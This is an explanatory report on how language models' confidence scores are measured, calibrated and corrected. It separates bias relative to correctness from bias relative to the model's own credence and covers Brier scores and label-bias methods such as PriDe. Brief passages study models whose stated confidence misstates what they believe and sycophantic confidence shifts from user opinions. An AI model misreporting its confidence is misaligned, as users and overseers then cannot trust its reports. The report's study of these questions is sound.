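# Bias relative to correctness and bias relative to a language model's own credence

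## What a confidence score can be biased against

Users and researchers often want a number for how likely a large language model's answer is to be right. People use these confidence scores to decide which answers to check, and engineers use them to decide when an automated system should stop and ask for help. The scores change with the wording of the request, and researchers often call this change a bias. For example, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) named one such effect an "ownership bias" in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*.

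Suppose a model gives a claim 80% confidence under one wording and 60% under another. The difference alone doesn't show that the 80% is biased. Showing that requires a standard to compare it with, and there are two obvious candidates. The first is how often claims of this sort are true. If 60% of them are true, the first wording's score is too high; if 80% are, the second's is too low; and if 70% are, both are off by 10 points. The second standard is the model's own credence. If the model in some sense believes the claim to degree 0.6, the first wording overstates that belief, regardless of how often such claims are true.

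A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Philosophers dispute whether language models have credences at all. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) judged it plausible that they do but found the evidence inconclusive. *Reported confidence* is the number a researcher gets from a model by some method, and *elicitation* is the prompt and procedure used to get it. The *label* is the answer that a dataset counts as correct, and the *outcome* is 1 if the model's answer is correct according to the label and 0 if it is not. In the example, the 80% and the 60% are both reported confidences, and nobody directly observes the model's credence, if it has one.

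### Three ways of reading a number off a model

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. In an example from Keeling and Street, a researcher types "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and if the model replies "75%", its reported confidence is 0.75. Some researchers ask for a phrase instead of a number. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten phrases, from "No chance" for probabilities up to 0.1 to "Almost certain" for those above 0.9.

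A researcher can also measure confidence by counting how often repeated samples agree. Language models normally choose each word at random, with some words more likely than others, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. If a researcher asks a model 100 times who directed *Fight Club* and 95 replies name David Fincher, the reported confidence is about 0.95. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, it is about 0.40. The count depends partly on temperature, a setting the user controls that makes the word probabilities more or less even.

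The token probability method takes confidence directly from the model's output probabilities instead of sampling answers. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and at every step the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The researcher enters "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and looks up the probability of the token "True". If that probability is 0.75, the reported confidence is 0.75. For an answer several tokens long, researchers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. The method requires access to the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

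The three methods can give different results, and critics doubt that any of them tracks a credence, so some researchers compare them. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses the same 1,000 questions in each language to compare token probabilities, how often each answer appears in ten samples, a stated percentage, and the hedging words in the model's reply.

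Even within one method, wording can change a confidence score a great deal. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) ran a large-scale version of the opening example on 20 pairings of five open models with four question-answering datasets. They kept every answer and its label fixed and measured the token probability of the same answer after different pieces of text. The mean was .149 after a bare question and .732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which requested a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Within pairings, the mean was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 after the bare question and above it in all 20 after the fuller prompt, so the same answers looked underconfident or overconfident depending on the text before them.

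Kim and Kang rejected, for their own measurements, the idea that a *neutral prompt*, meaning one without the feature under test, shows what the model believes: "No context is a neutral token baseline". They found large differences even between prompts that didn't mention confidence, and advised choosing the context based on how the score will be used. That is sensible advice for someone who needs a working score, but it leaves open which score, if any, matches the model's belief.

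### Calibration belongs to a set of answers

Most studies compare reported confidence with the facts. The usual standard is *calibration*, meaning that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) call this a "population-level property" in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. A model that reports 0.7 for every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its reports don't show which answers are correct.

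*Expected calibration error* measures how far a set of answers falls short of that standard. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by reported confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

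Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Ten bins of equal width are common. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 40 are correct, and 60% to another 50, of which 30 are correct. The 90% bin has a gap of 0.10 and the 60% bin has none, so the expected calibration error is half of 0.10, or 0.05.

The *Brier score* works answer by answer, without bins. It is the mean squared difference between reported confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

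$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} (r_i - y_i)^2$$

where $r_i$ is the reported confidence in answer $i$ and $y_i$ is its outcome. A correct answer at 90% costs 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.81. At 60% the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. Over the hundred answers above, the average comes to 0.205.

Two ways of assigning confidence can be almost equally well calibrated but have different Brier scores. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, and scored several artificial ways of assigning confidence. One gave every answer 0.5. Since half of all the answers were correct, its expected calibration error was zero, but its Brier score was 0.25. Another gave each answer the true chance of success on that question. Its calibration error was 0.01, and its Brier score was better, at 0.17. On an easy question,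 the two methods might assign 0.5 and 0.95 to the same answer, and both count as calibrated, so calibration cannot determine what confidence a particular claim should get.

A credence concerns a single proposition, so a single report can overstate or understate it. Suppose a model reports 0.8 confidence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* when its credence is 0.6. The report overstates the credence by 0.2. Fincher did direct the film, so the outcome is 1 and the report also falls 0.2 short of it. That shortfall alone is not a bias, because any report below certainty falls short when the claim is true. Only a pattern over many claims can show that reports run high or low against the facts.

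### One error, two parts

*Bias relative to correctness* is a systematic gap between reported confidence and how often the answers are correct. *Bias relative to credence* is a systematic gap between reported confidence and the model's own degree of belief. A simple identity connects them. Write $r$ for the report, $c$ for the credence and $y$ for the outcome:

$$r - y = (r - c) + (c - y)$$

The total error, $r - y$, is the sum of $r - c$, how far the report is from the credence, and $c - y$, how far the credence is from the facts. This holds for a single answer and for averages over many. If the reports for a batch of claims are all 0.8, the credences are all 0.6, and half the claims are true, the average error is 0.3, with 0.2 from the reports and 0.1 from the credences. If 80% of the claims are true, the average error is zero, but the reports are still 0.2 above the credences.

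Because the credence $c$ cancels, the equation holds for any value of $c$. It is useful for bookkeeping but can't be used to find the credence. Reports and labels determine only the left side. To divide the total, a researcher needs a value for $c$ from another source, which in practice is usually a second reported confidence obtained by a different method.

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models' average stated confidence on a difficult multiple-choice exam with ten options per question was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, but only 25 to 60 points above their average token probability. If token probability stands in for the models' credence, $c$, the second gap is the part of the error due to reporting, and the rest is the amount by which token probability exceeded accuracy. The reporting part is bias relative to credence only if token probability is a fair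 stand-in, which these figures don't establish.

A study's *reference point* is what it compares reported confidence with when it calls a shift a bias. Besides correctness and credence, a third possible reference point is the *warranted update*, the change in confidence that the evidence in the prompt justifies, whether or not the resulting number is correct. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a remark about the model's earlier answers before the question. Average stated confidence rose from 8.43 to 8.81 out of 10 after praise and to 8.61 after criticism, although criticism, if it is evidence of anything, is a reason for less confidence.

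A study's terminology is a poor guide to which reference point it used. Zhang and colleagues reserve "calibration" for comparisons with correctness and use other terms for a mismatch between stated confidence and internal signals. Other papers don't follow this usage. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), "faithful calibration" means agreement between the confidence a model's wording conveys and its intrinsic confidence, which doesn't involve a correctness label. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) does need the label to define "faithfulness", which depends on how much the confidence would have to change once the label is known.

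Sometimes both meanings appear in a single argument. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied models that forecast real events. They used *probes*, small classifiers trained to read some quantity from a model's internal activations, and found that the probes were much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. The title describes a belief that the model holds but doesn't state, but the researchers trained the probes to predict whether a forecast was correct. The probes' success is good evidence that the activations contain information about correctness. Better calibration cannot establish the further claim that a probe's output is also the model's credence.

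### Who needs which comparison

Someone who relies on a confidence score cares about its total error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe two hypothetical models that are each right 90% of the time. If one of them reports low confidence on its wrong answers, its users know what to double-check, while users of the other have no warning. A patient asking about a drug dose wants "80%" to mean that about eight in ten such answers are right, whether the number came from a belief, a formula applied afterwards, or a separate program.

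A researcher testing honesty needs to measure the gap between a model's reported confidence and its belief. Good calibration doesn't show that a model is honest, because the model could achieve it by imitating the way a well-calibrated person talks. Stephanie Lin and colleagues raised this objection in 2022, and Keeling and Street take it up. Poor calibration doesn't prove dishonesty either. A model that reports 90% because its credence is 0.9, and is right only half the time, is overconfident but honest. Subtracting 40 points from each of its reports would give users a number they could rely on, but each report would then misstate what the model believes.

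## When the two kinds of bias agree and when they conflict

A prompt that moves a report away from a model's credence can make the report more or less accurate, depending on how well the credence matched the facts. A little algebra with the Brier score shows this dependence.

### Squaring the error

Start from the earlier identity for report, credence and outcome, $r - y = (r - c) + (c - y)$. Square both sides and average over many questions, writing $E$ for the average:

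$$E[(r-y)^2] = E[(r-c)^2] + E[(c-y)^2] + 2\,E[(r-c)(c-y)]$$

The left side is the expected Brier score of the reports. The first term on the right is the mean squared distance between report and credence, and the second is the Brier score the model would get by reporting its credence unchanged. The last term, the cross term, can be positive or negative. If a model's credences are too high on average, the cross term is negative when every report is a fixed amount below the credence and positive when every report is a fixed amount above it.

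The cross term is zero if

$$E[y \mid r, c] = c$$

In words, the credence has to be calibrated even for someone who also knows the report. Take all the questions on which the model's credence is 0.7. If 70% of those answers are correct where the report is 0.6, and also where the report is 0.9, the condition holds for that credence. To see why the cross term then disappears, look at a group of questions that share one report and one credence. Within the group $r - c$ is a constant, and $c - y$ averages to zero, so their product averages to zero as well. The same goes for every other group, which leaves

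$$E[(r-y)^2] = E[(c-y)^2] + E[(r-c)^2]$$

A square is never negative, so every departure from the credence worsens the expected Brier score. Since $c - y$ averages to zero, the average gap between report and outcome also equals the average gap between report and credence, so the two kinds of bias are equal.

The same is true of other scores. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves a theorem for all proper scoring rules, which are scores that a forecaster optimises on average by reporting the true probability. The theorem implies that, under the condition above, departing from the credence cannot improve the expected score.

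Ordinary calibration of the credence is a weaker requirement, and it isn't enough. Suppose a model has credence 0.7 on every question and gets 70% right, so its credences are calibrated. A developer passes them through a second program that has data on which topics the model handles well. The program outputs 0.9 on half the questions, where 90% of the answers are correct, and 0.5 on the other half, where 50% are. The credences alone have a Brier score of 0.21. The program's reports differ from the credences by 0.2 on every question, but they have a better score, 0.17, because they contain information that the credences lack.

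Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, studied this stronger condition for several forecasters predicting the same events. They call a forecaster cross-calibrated if its probabilities remain correct for someone who knows everyone's forecasts. Here the two forecasts are the model's credence and its report. The condition is hard to check. Strähl and Ziegel simulated an older test that sorts each of two forecasts into five intervals and examines all 25 combinations. A cross-calibrated forecaster passed in only 11% of runs with 10,000 forecasts each, and in 85% of runs with a million. They devised tests that work with far smaller samples, but those also need both forecasts as input, and nobody has a list of a model's credences.

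Ordinary calibration is enough if the report depends only on the credence, so that a credence of 0.7, for example, always produces the same report. In that case, knowing the report adds no information beyond the credence.

### Three cases at 70% accuracy

In the following cases the model gives the same report to every question in a set and answers 70% of them correctly. For a constant report $r$ and a share $q$ of correct answers, the Brier score is

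$$(r-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives for each bin of forecasts. With $q = 0.7$ the second part is always 0.21, and only the distance between the report and 0.7 matters.

| Case | Credence before prompt | Credence after prompt | Report | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 → 0.75 | 0.25 → 0.2125 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 → 0.9 | 0.21 → 0.25 |
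| 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 → 0.9 | 0.21 → 0.25 |

In case 1 the model is overconfident in its beliefs, and a prompt lowers the report without changing them. The report was equal to the credence and is now 0.15 below it, so the prompt has created a bias relative to credence, but it has also removed three quarters of the gap between report and accuracy. The three terms of the equation are 0.0225, 0.25 and −0.06. The score improves because the negative cross term is larger in size than the 0.0225 added by moving the report away from the credence. Any report between 0.5 and 0.9 would score better than the original 0.9, even if it weren't close to the accuracy.

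Something like this may have happened in an experiment in *SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, to count objects and state its confidence. Under an ordinary prompt, answers with 100% confidence were correct only about half the time. The researchers then added an instruction to be very cautious and "assign low confidence to most of your answers". With this instruction, about 90% of the answers at 100% confidence were correct, as were about 10% of those at 10% confidence. Expected calibration error fell by 16%. The instruction contains no evidence about the number of objects, so it more likely changed what the model reported than what it believed. The researchers didn't measure the model's credence, though, and didn't need to, since their aim was to improve calibration.

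In case 2, the model's credence is 0.7, which matches the facts, and a prompt raises its report to 0.9. The condition for agreement holds, so the Brier score rises by the squared departure, 0.04. The shift is therefore a bias relative to both correctness and the model's own credence.

### Credence before the prompt and after it

Case 3 has the same reports and outcomes as case 2, so a researcher who has only those cannot tell the two apart. In case 3, however, the prompt moves the credence itself from 0.7 to 0.9, and the report follows. The report is now too high relative to correctness but matches the model's current credence, and a model asked for its honest opinion should report 0.9. A user's stated opinion might affect credence in this way. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), such opinions raised models' confidence most on difficult questions.

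"The model's credence" is therefore ambiguous whenever a prompt might change it. Let $c_0$ be the credence before the prompt and $c_1$ the credence after it. In case 3, $r - c_0$ is 0.2 and $r - c_1$ is zero. In case 2, both are 0.2. Misreporting is a gap between the report and $c_1$, because a report given after the prompt can only be faithful to what the model believes at that point. The change from $c_0$ to $c_1$ may still be a fault, but one in how the model forms beliefs.

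*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in a model's stated belief or behaviour when context is added to the prompt. Cases 2 and 3 both count as belief shifts because the model's statement changes in both. This definition is reasonable for studying what models say and do after long conversations, but it does not distinguish a change in credence from a change in what the model reports.

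Some evidence suggests that context changes more than the wording of a model's output. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Gemma 3, an open Google model, to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They then replayed a conversation about machine consciousness to the model and applied the probe at each turn. Over the conversation, the probe's output reversed on questions tied to the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", but stayed roughly the same on basic science questions. To try to rule out the possibility that the probe merely tracks which answer the model is about to give, they had included training examples in which the user had declared an "opposite day" and the model was supposed to answer everything wrongly.

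This looks like case 3, where the credence changes along with the report. But the researchers suggest that the model may be playing a role that the conversation cues, and the effect was much weaker when the same kind of content was presented as a science fiction story. If the activations represent what is true for the character it is playing, the model's own credence might not have changed, and the example would belong with case 2.

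Whether a move from $c_0$ to $c_1$ is a fault depends on what the prompt contained. In case 3 accuracy stays at 70%, so the prompt did not help the model answer the questions. If the prompt had instead supplied a useful document and accuracy had risen to 90%, the same 20-point rise from $c_0$ to $c_1$ would have been a warranted update. A report of 0.9 would then have a Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.13 for a report of 0.7.

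Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) turned this idea into a test in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*. They gave models the same medical case or factual question with different subsets of the evidence, measured the model's success rate on each subset, and required its confidence to change by as much as the success rate did. A model that is right 50% of the time from a patient's history alone and 90% of the time with the test results added fails this requirement if it reports 70% confidence both times, even though it is calibrated on average. Training a model's confidence to match the measured success rates reduced the Brier score by up to 60%. The method judges the size of an update by how much the added evidence changes accuracy, so it doesn't require knowing what the model believed.

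### Hard tests and easy tests

Case 1 depended on the model being overconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that whether a real model is overconfident varies with the difficulty of the questions. They registered their analysis plan in advance and tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, including trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles. The models stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 1, and on multiple-choice questions they gave a probability for every option. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

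That average combines opposite errors. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, stated 71% confidence on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test and got 45% right. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, it stated 83% and got 99% right. All the models except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, were underconfident on the SAT questions and on a set of science questions. People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have known since the 1970s as the *hard-easy effect*.

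Logic puzzles and reading questions differ in more than difficulty, and Michael and colleagues made the comparison between tests only after seeing the data. To vary only difficulty, they built LifeEval, which gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers computed the true probability from US government life tables, so they could compare each stated probability with it instead of with a single outcome. The models' stated probability averaged 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the true figure was 92.0%.

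The effect varied greatly between models. For every 10 points of added difficulty, overconfidence grew by about 7 points in the six chat models and by less than 2 in the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For Claude Haiku 3 it grew by almost 10 points, so its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. Some models may have memorised the life tables. A model acting as judge found clear signs of this in 22% of the responses, but the effect remained in the half of the responses that showed no signs.

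Newer systems still show both errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes underconfidence on an easier mathematics benchmark and overconfidence on two harder ones. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested a model on much harder problems, asking it to estimate its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% every time. The estimates were still informative, since the model settled 3 of the 8 conjectures to which it gave between 80% and 89%, but only 2 of the 42 to which it gave between 50% and 59%.

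Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to noise. Confidence is an imperfect signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder, and it ends up too high on hard tests and too low on easy ones. This explanation leaves open where the noise enters. The models' credences might respond too little to difficulty, which would be an error in $c - y$. Or the credences might be fine while the stated numbers stay close to habitual values, which would be an error in $r - c$. Either error would produce the figures above.

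### The same cut on two tests

Now suppose that a new prompt lowers every one of Claude Sonnet 4's reports by 10 points and leaves its answers alone. Lowering all reports by an amount $d$ changes the Brier score by

$$d^2 - 2d\,E[r-y]$$

so the effect depends only on the size of the cut and the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On the logic puzzles that gap was +26 points, and the cut would improve the Brier score by 0.042. On the reading questions the gap was −16 points, and the same cut would make the score worse by 0.042. A researcher who compares confidence with correctness would call the prompt a correction after running the first test and a bias after running the second.

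The reports can have the same relation to the model's credences on the puzzles and the reading questions. If the original reports matched the credences, the cut leaves every report on both tests 10 points below the credence. If the original reports were all 10 points above the credences, the cut makes every report faithful, but the score on the reading questions still gets worse. Whether the prompt improves the score depends on each test's labels.

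Methods for improving calibration run into this problem. The full SteerConf method uses five prompts for each question, ranging from very cautious to very confident. It then multiplies the average confidence by two factors, each at most 1, that shrink when the answers or the confidence scores disagree. When Meta's Llama 3 answered without step-by-step reasoning, the method reduced calibration error from 74.8 to 45.2 points on school mathematics problems but increased it from 15.0 to 26.5 points on business ethics questions.

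Fitting a correction to labelled answers has the same limitation. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) fitted formulas that convert a model's raw confidence into a better calibrated number, sometimes with as few as 50 labelled examples. A formula fitted on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved calibration on a harder version, but formulas fitted on the harder version generally made calibration worse on the original. An engineer can collect labels for each new kind of question and refit the formula, but the formula will then differ from test to test even if the relation between the model's reports and its credences stays the same.

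## Correcting a preference for certain answer labels

Unlike the formulas that Ma and colleagues fitted, some methods don't require questions with known answers. They measure which answers a model favours regardless of the question, then remove that preference. Researchers often call the possible answers "labels" and the preference "label bias", although so far in this report "label" has meant the correct answer. These methods don't necessarily measure bias relative to credence, even though they work without correct answers and one method's inventors wrote that it isolates the model's "true belief". Each method has to assume what the probabilities would look like without the preference, and researchers have judged the methods mainly by accuracy.

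### Setting the zero point with "N/A"

In an influential early study, *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to classify texts. They gave it a few worked examples followed by a new text, and compared the probabilities of the possible answers as the next word. With a small version of GPT-3 and four film reviews as examples, changing only the order of the examples could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The model favoured answers that appeared often in the examples or near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training text. When sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

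Their remedy, *contextual calibration*, starts by replacing the new text with something that has no content, such as "N/A". After one negative example ("Subpar acting.") and one positive example ("Beautiful film."), GPT-3 classified "N/A" as positive with probability 61.8%. Zhao and colleagues reasoned that the figure should have been 50%. They therefore divided the probability of each answer by its probability for "N/A":

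$$\tilde p(y) \propto \frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{N/A}}(y)}$$

By construction, the correction gives "N/A" equal probabilities of being positive and negative. The probability of "positive" falls from 0.65 to 0.53 for one review and from 0.58 to 0.46 for another, which changes the second review's classification to negative.

"Calibrate" has a different meaning here than in the earlier sections. Zhao and colleagues compare their procedure to zeroing a weighing scale before use and distinguish it from matching confidence to accuracy. They measured its success by accuracy, which rose by up to 30 percentage points, from 43.9% to 73.9%, when the largest GPT-3 model sorted news stories into four topics without examples. Accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest probability. The review now at 0.53 would count the same at 0.99, so a gain in accuracy can't show that the new numbers are good measures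 of confidence, let alone of credence.

The 50% target is also open to question. Suppose a prompt contains three positive reviews and one negative one. A person guessing the category of a fifth review without reading it might reasonably lean towards positive, because the examples are some evidence of how common each category is. If most reviews in the collection were positive, this lean would be warranted. Zhao and colleagues count it as a bias, and note that it lowers accuracy so much because their review dataset has equal numbers of each category.

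The researchers also used accuracy to choose the empty input that sets the zero point. On film reviews, using "the" raised accuracy from 66.5% without correction to 69.1%, and using "the man." raised it to 79.4%. On news stories, "the man." was worse than several alternatives, including a string of random letters. For their main experiments, the researchers averaged three inputs ("N/A", a placeholder for a missing word, and no text) because this combination gave the best results on the news stories. They therefore needed correct answers to choose this version of the correction, although applying it requires none.

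### When "N/A" has content

In some tasks, "N/A" isn't an empty input. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested contextual calibration on QNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. When both the question and the sentence are "N/A", the two texts match, so the model tends to say that the sentence contains the answer. Contextual calibration treats this tendency as a general preference for that label and corrects for it on every input. With this correction, the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, fell from 81.2% to 56.9%.

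A year or two after contextual calibration appeared, researchers were already looking for better empty inputs. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, proposed *domain-context calibration*, which uses random words from the texts that the model has to classify. They showed why the source of the words matters with GPT-J, an open model, and a dataset of tweets that people had marked as hateful or neutral. Given random English words, the model had no preference between the two categories. Given random words from the tweets, it assigned 95% to "hate", although the dataset has nearly equal numbers of both. On three sets of tweets, without examples in the prompt, contextual calibration lowered GPT-J's average score from 56.0 to 30.9, and domain-context calibration raised it to 65.9. (The score, macro-F1, resembles accuracy but gives each category equal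 weight.)

The 95% may not reflect a preference. A jumble of words from a collection that is half hate speech may well contain slurs, and a reader who had to classify it might also choose "hate". Fei and colleagues define label bias as something that makes the model's probabilities differ from the actual relation between texts and categories. This definition measures bias against correctness, so it doesn't matter whether the 95% comes from a preference for the label or from the model's assessment of the words.

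Random words also failed on QNLI, where domain-context calibration reduced PaLM 2-S's accuracy to 65.6%. Zhou, Wan and colleagues therefore gave up on empty inputs. Their method, *Batch Calibration*, averages the model's probabilities over a batch of $M$ real texts and treats the average as the preference:

$$\hat p(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x_i)$$

It then divides each text's probabilities by this average. About ten texts are enough for good results. Accuracy on QNLI rose to 82.5%, and the average for PaLM 2-S over 13 tasks rose from 66.2% to 74.4%.

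Batch Calibration replaces the assumption about empty inputs with the assumption that a model without a preference would, on average over the batch, spread its probability evenly over the answers. Suppose that 80% of the reviews in a batch really are positive and that the model's credences are calibrated. Its average probability for "positive" is then 0.8, and Batch Calibration treats the excess over 0.5 as a preference and removes it. This lowers a reported probability of 0.7 to 0.37, even though 0.7 was the model's credence and 70% of the reviews with that credence are positive. The method also lowered accuracy in some tests. With the larger PaLM 2-L, accuracy fell by about 3 points on each of two paraphrase datasets. A variant adjusts the strength of the correction using 128 examples with known answers.

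Later work treats the preference as depending on the particular prompt. In *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe a model as updating its beliefs as it reads examples, with larger updates after examples whose answers it had thought unlikely. They trained a small network to use these surprises to predict how far the examples had shifted the model towards each answer, and to cancel the shift. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 points for one model and 3.5 for another. In their theory, the shift is a change in what the model believes, like the move from $c_0$ to $c_1$ in the previous section. They correct it because doing so improves accuracy, and they trained the network on correct answers.

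The older corrections don't always even out a model's answers. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) had two open models look for faults in computer logs, half of which contained a fault. They tested 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and called a combination lopsided if the model reported a fault in more than 85% or fewer than 15% of cases. Eleven combinations were lopsided without correction, 10 with contextual calibration and 12 with Batch Calibration. None of the eight combinations that included similar past cases in the prompt was lopsided before correction, but contextual calibration made two of them lopsided.

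### Dividing out a preference for option letters

Multiple-choice questions isolate a preference better because a researcher can move an option from A to B without changing its content. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models this way in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. On 1,000 exam questions with correct answers split evenly among the four letters, Meta's llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 favored C.

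A model could prefer an option because of its letter or because of its place in the list. When the researchers shuffled the letters, so that B could stand in front of any option, GPT-3.5's unevenness hardly changed. When they removed the letters and asked for the text of the option, the unevenness almost disappeared. GPT-3.5's preference was therefore mostly for the letter, but some other models remained clearly uneven without letters. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias did not help.

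To correct the preference, Zheng and colleagues developed a method called PriDe, for "debiasing with prior estimation". It assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is the product of two factors:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(i) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{prior}}(i)\,P_{\text{debiased}}(o_i)$$

Here $i$ is a letter, $o_i$ is the option at that letter, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. $P_{\text{prior}}$ is the model's preference among the letters. $P_{\text{debiased}}$ is a distribution over the options themselves, and the researchers call it the model's "true belief" about the content.

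To separate the factors, they assume that the distribution over options doesn't depend on the order of the options. They also assume that the preference among letters doesn't depend on that order, although it may vary with the question. Both assumptions are plausible for a list of capital cities, but less so for an option like "none of the above", which makes sense at the end of a list and reads oddly at the start.

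The researchers then show the model the same question in several orders, so that each option appears once at each letter. With four options this takes four orders. For each letter they take the geometric mean of its probability over the $n$ orders and rescale the results to add up to 1:

$$P_{\text{prior}}(i) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{orders}} \log P_{\text{observed}}(i)\right)$$

This works because every option contributes once to every letter's mean, so the options affect all letters equally and any difference between the means must come from the preference. Dividing the observed probabilities by the preference leaves the distribution over options.

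Doing this for every question would be slow, so PriDe estimates the preference from a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and uses the average for the rest. This adds a third assumption, that the preference is similar from question to question. The evidence for it is fairly good. The estimates were stable whether the sample was 2% or 20% of the questions, and correcting for preferences estimated in one subject also reduced the unevenness in others, though accuracy sometimes fell slightly.

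### One question, two "true beliefs"

An example with two options shows how much depends on the formula. Suppose a model believes that the first option is correct to degree 0.6 and the second to degree 0.4, and that its preference for the letters A and B is 0.7 to 0.3. If the first option stands at A, its observed probability is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.6}{0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4} = 0.778$$

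If the options change places, the first option stands at B, and its probability is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.4} = 0.391$$

PriDe estimates the label preference from the observed probabilities. The letter A had probability 0.778 in the first order and 0.609 in the second, with a geometric mean of 0.688. For B, the geometric mean of 0.222 and 0.391 is 0.295. Rescaled to sum to 1, these means are 0.7 and 0.3, the same preference the example started with. Dividing each observed probability by the preference for its letter, then rescaling again, gives 0.6 for the first option in both orders.

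An older and simpler method averages the option's probability over the two orders, which gives 0.585. Both methods use the same two observations and neither uses the correct answer, but they give different estimates of the model's "true belief". The gap is small here because the letter preference is mild. If the preference were 0.95 to 0.05, PriDe would still recover 0.6, but the average would be 0.52. If the product formula holds, averaging over two options always gives a number between the belief and 0.5.

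Zheng and colleagues saw this flattening in their experiments. They suggest that averaging, like consulting several experts, leads to more deliberate, moderately confident predictions. But the flattening would follow from their formula even if the model's belief stayed the same throughout.

The answer of 0.6 depends on PriDe's formula. If the letter A instead adds a fixed number of percentage points to whatever option stands there, the belief is 0.585 and the letter adds or subtracts 19.3 points. Both accounts fit the two observations perfectly, because each has two unknowns. The example favours PriDe only because its observations come from PriDe's formula.

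PriDe uses both methods. It uses the average for questions in the estimation sample, because the model has already answered them in every order, and the division for the rest. A question like the one above would therefore come out at 0.585 if it were in the sample and at about 0.6 if it weren't. PriDe picks the same option either way, but the two numbers can't both be the model's credence.

More options would make it possible to test the product formula. Four options in four orders give 12 independent observations and only six unknowns, so the formula could fail to fit. But even a perfect fit would show only that the probabilities split into a part that depends on the letter and a part that depends on the option. The part that depends on the option might still include influences other than belief.

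*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to choose famous names over obscure ones, even when the obscure one is correct. The researchers measured fame by Wikipedia page views and adapted PriDe's formula to divide out the preference for fame instead of the preference for a letter. They call what remains a "popularity-free belief". PriDe itself leaves the preference for fame almost unchanged, because an option keeps its fame when it moves to a different letter. PriDe's estimate of the model's true belief therefore includes that preference.

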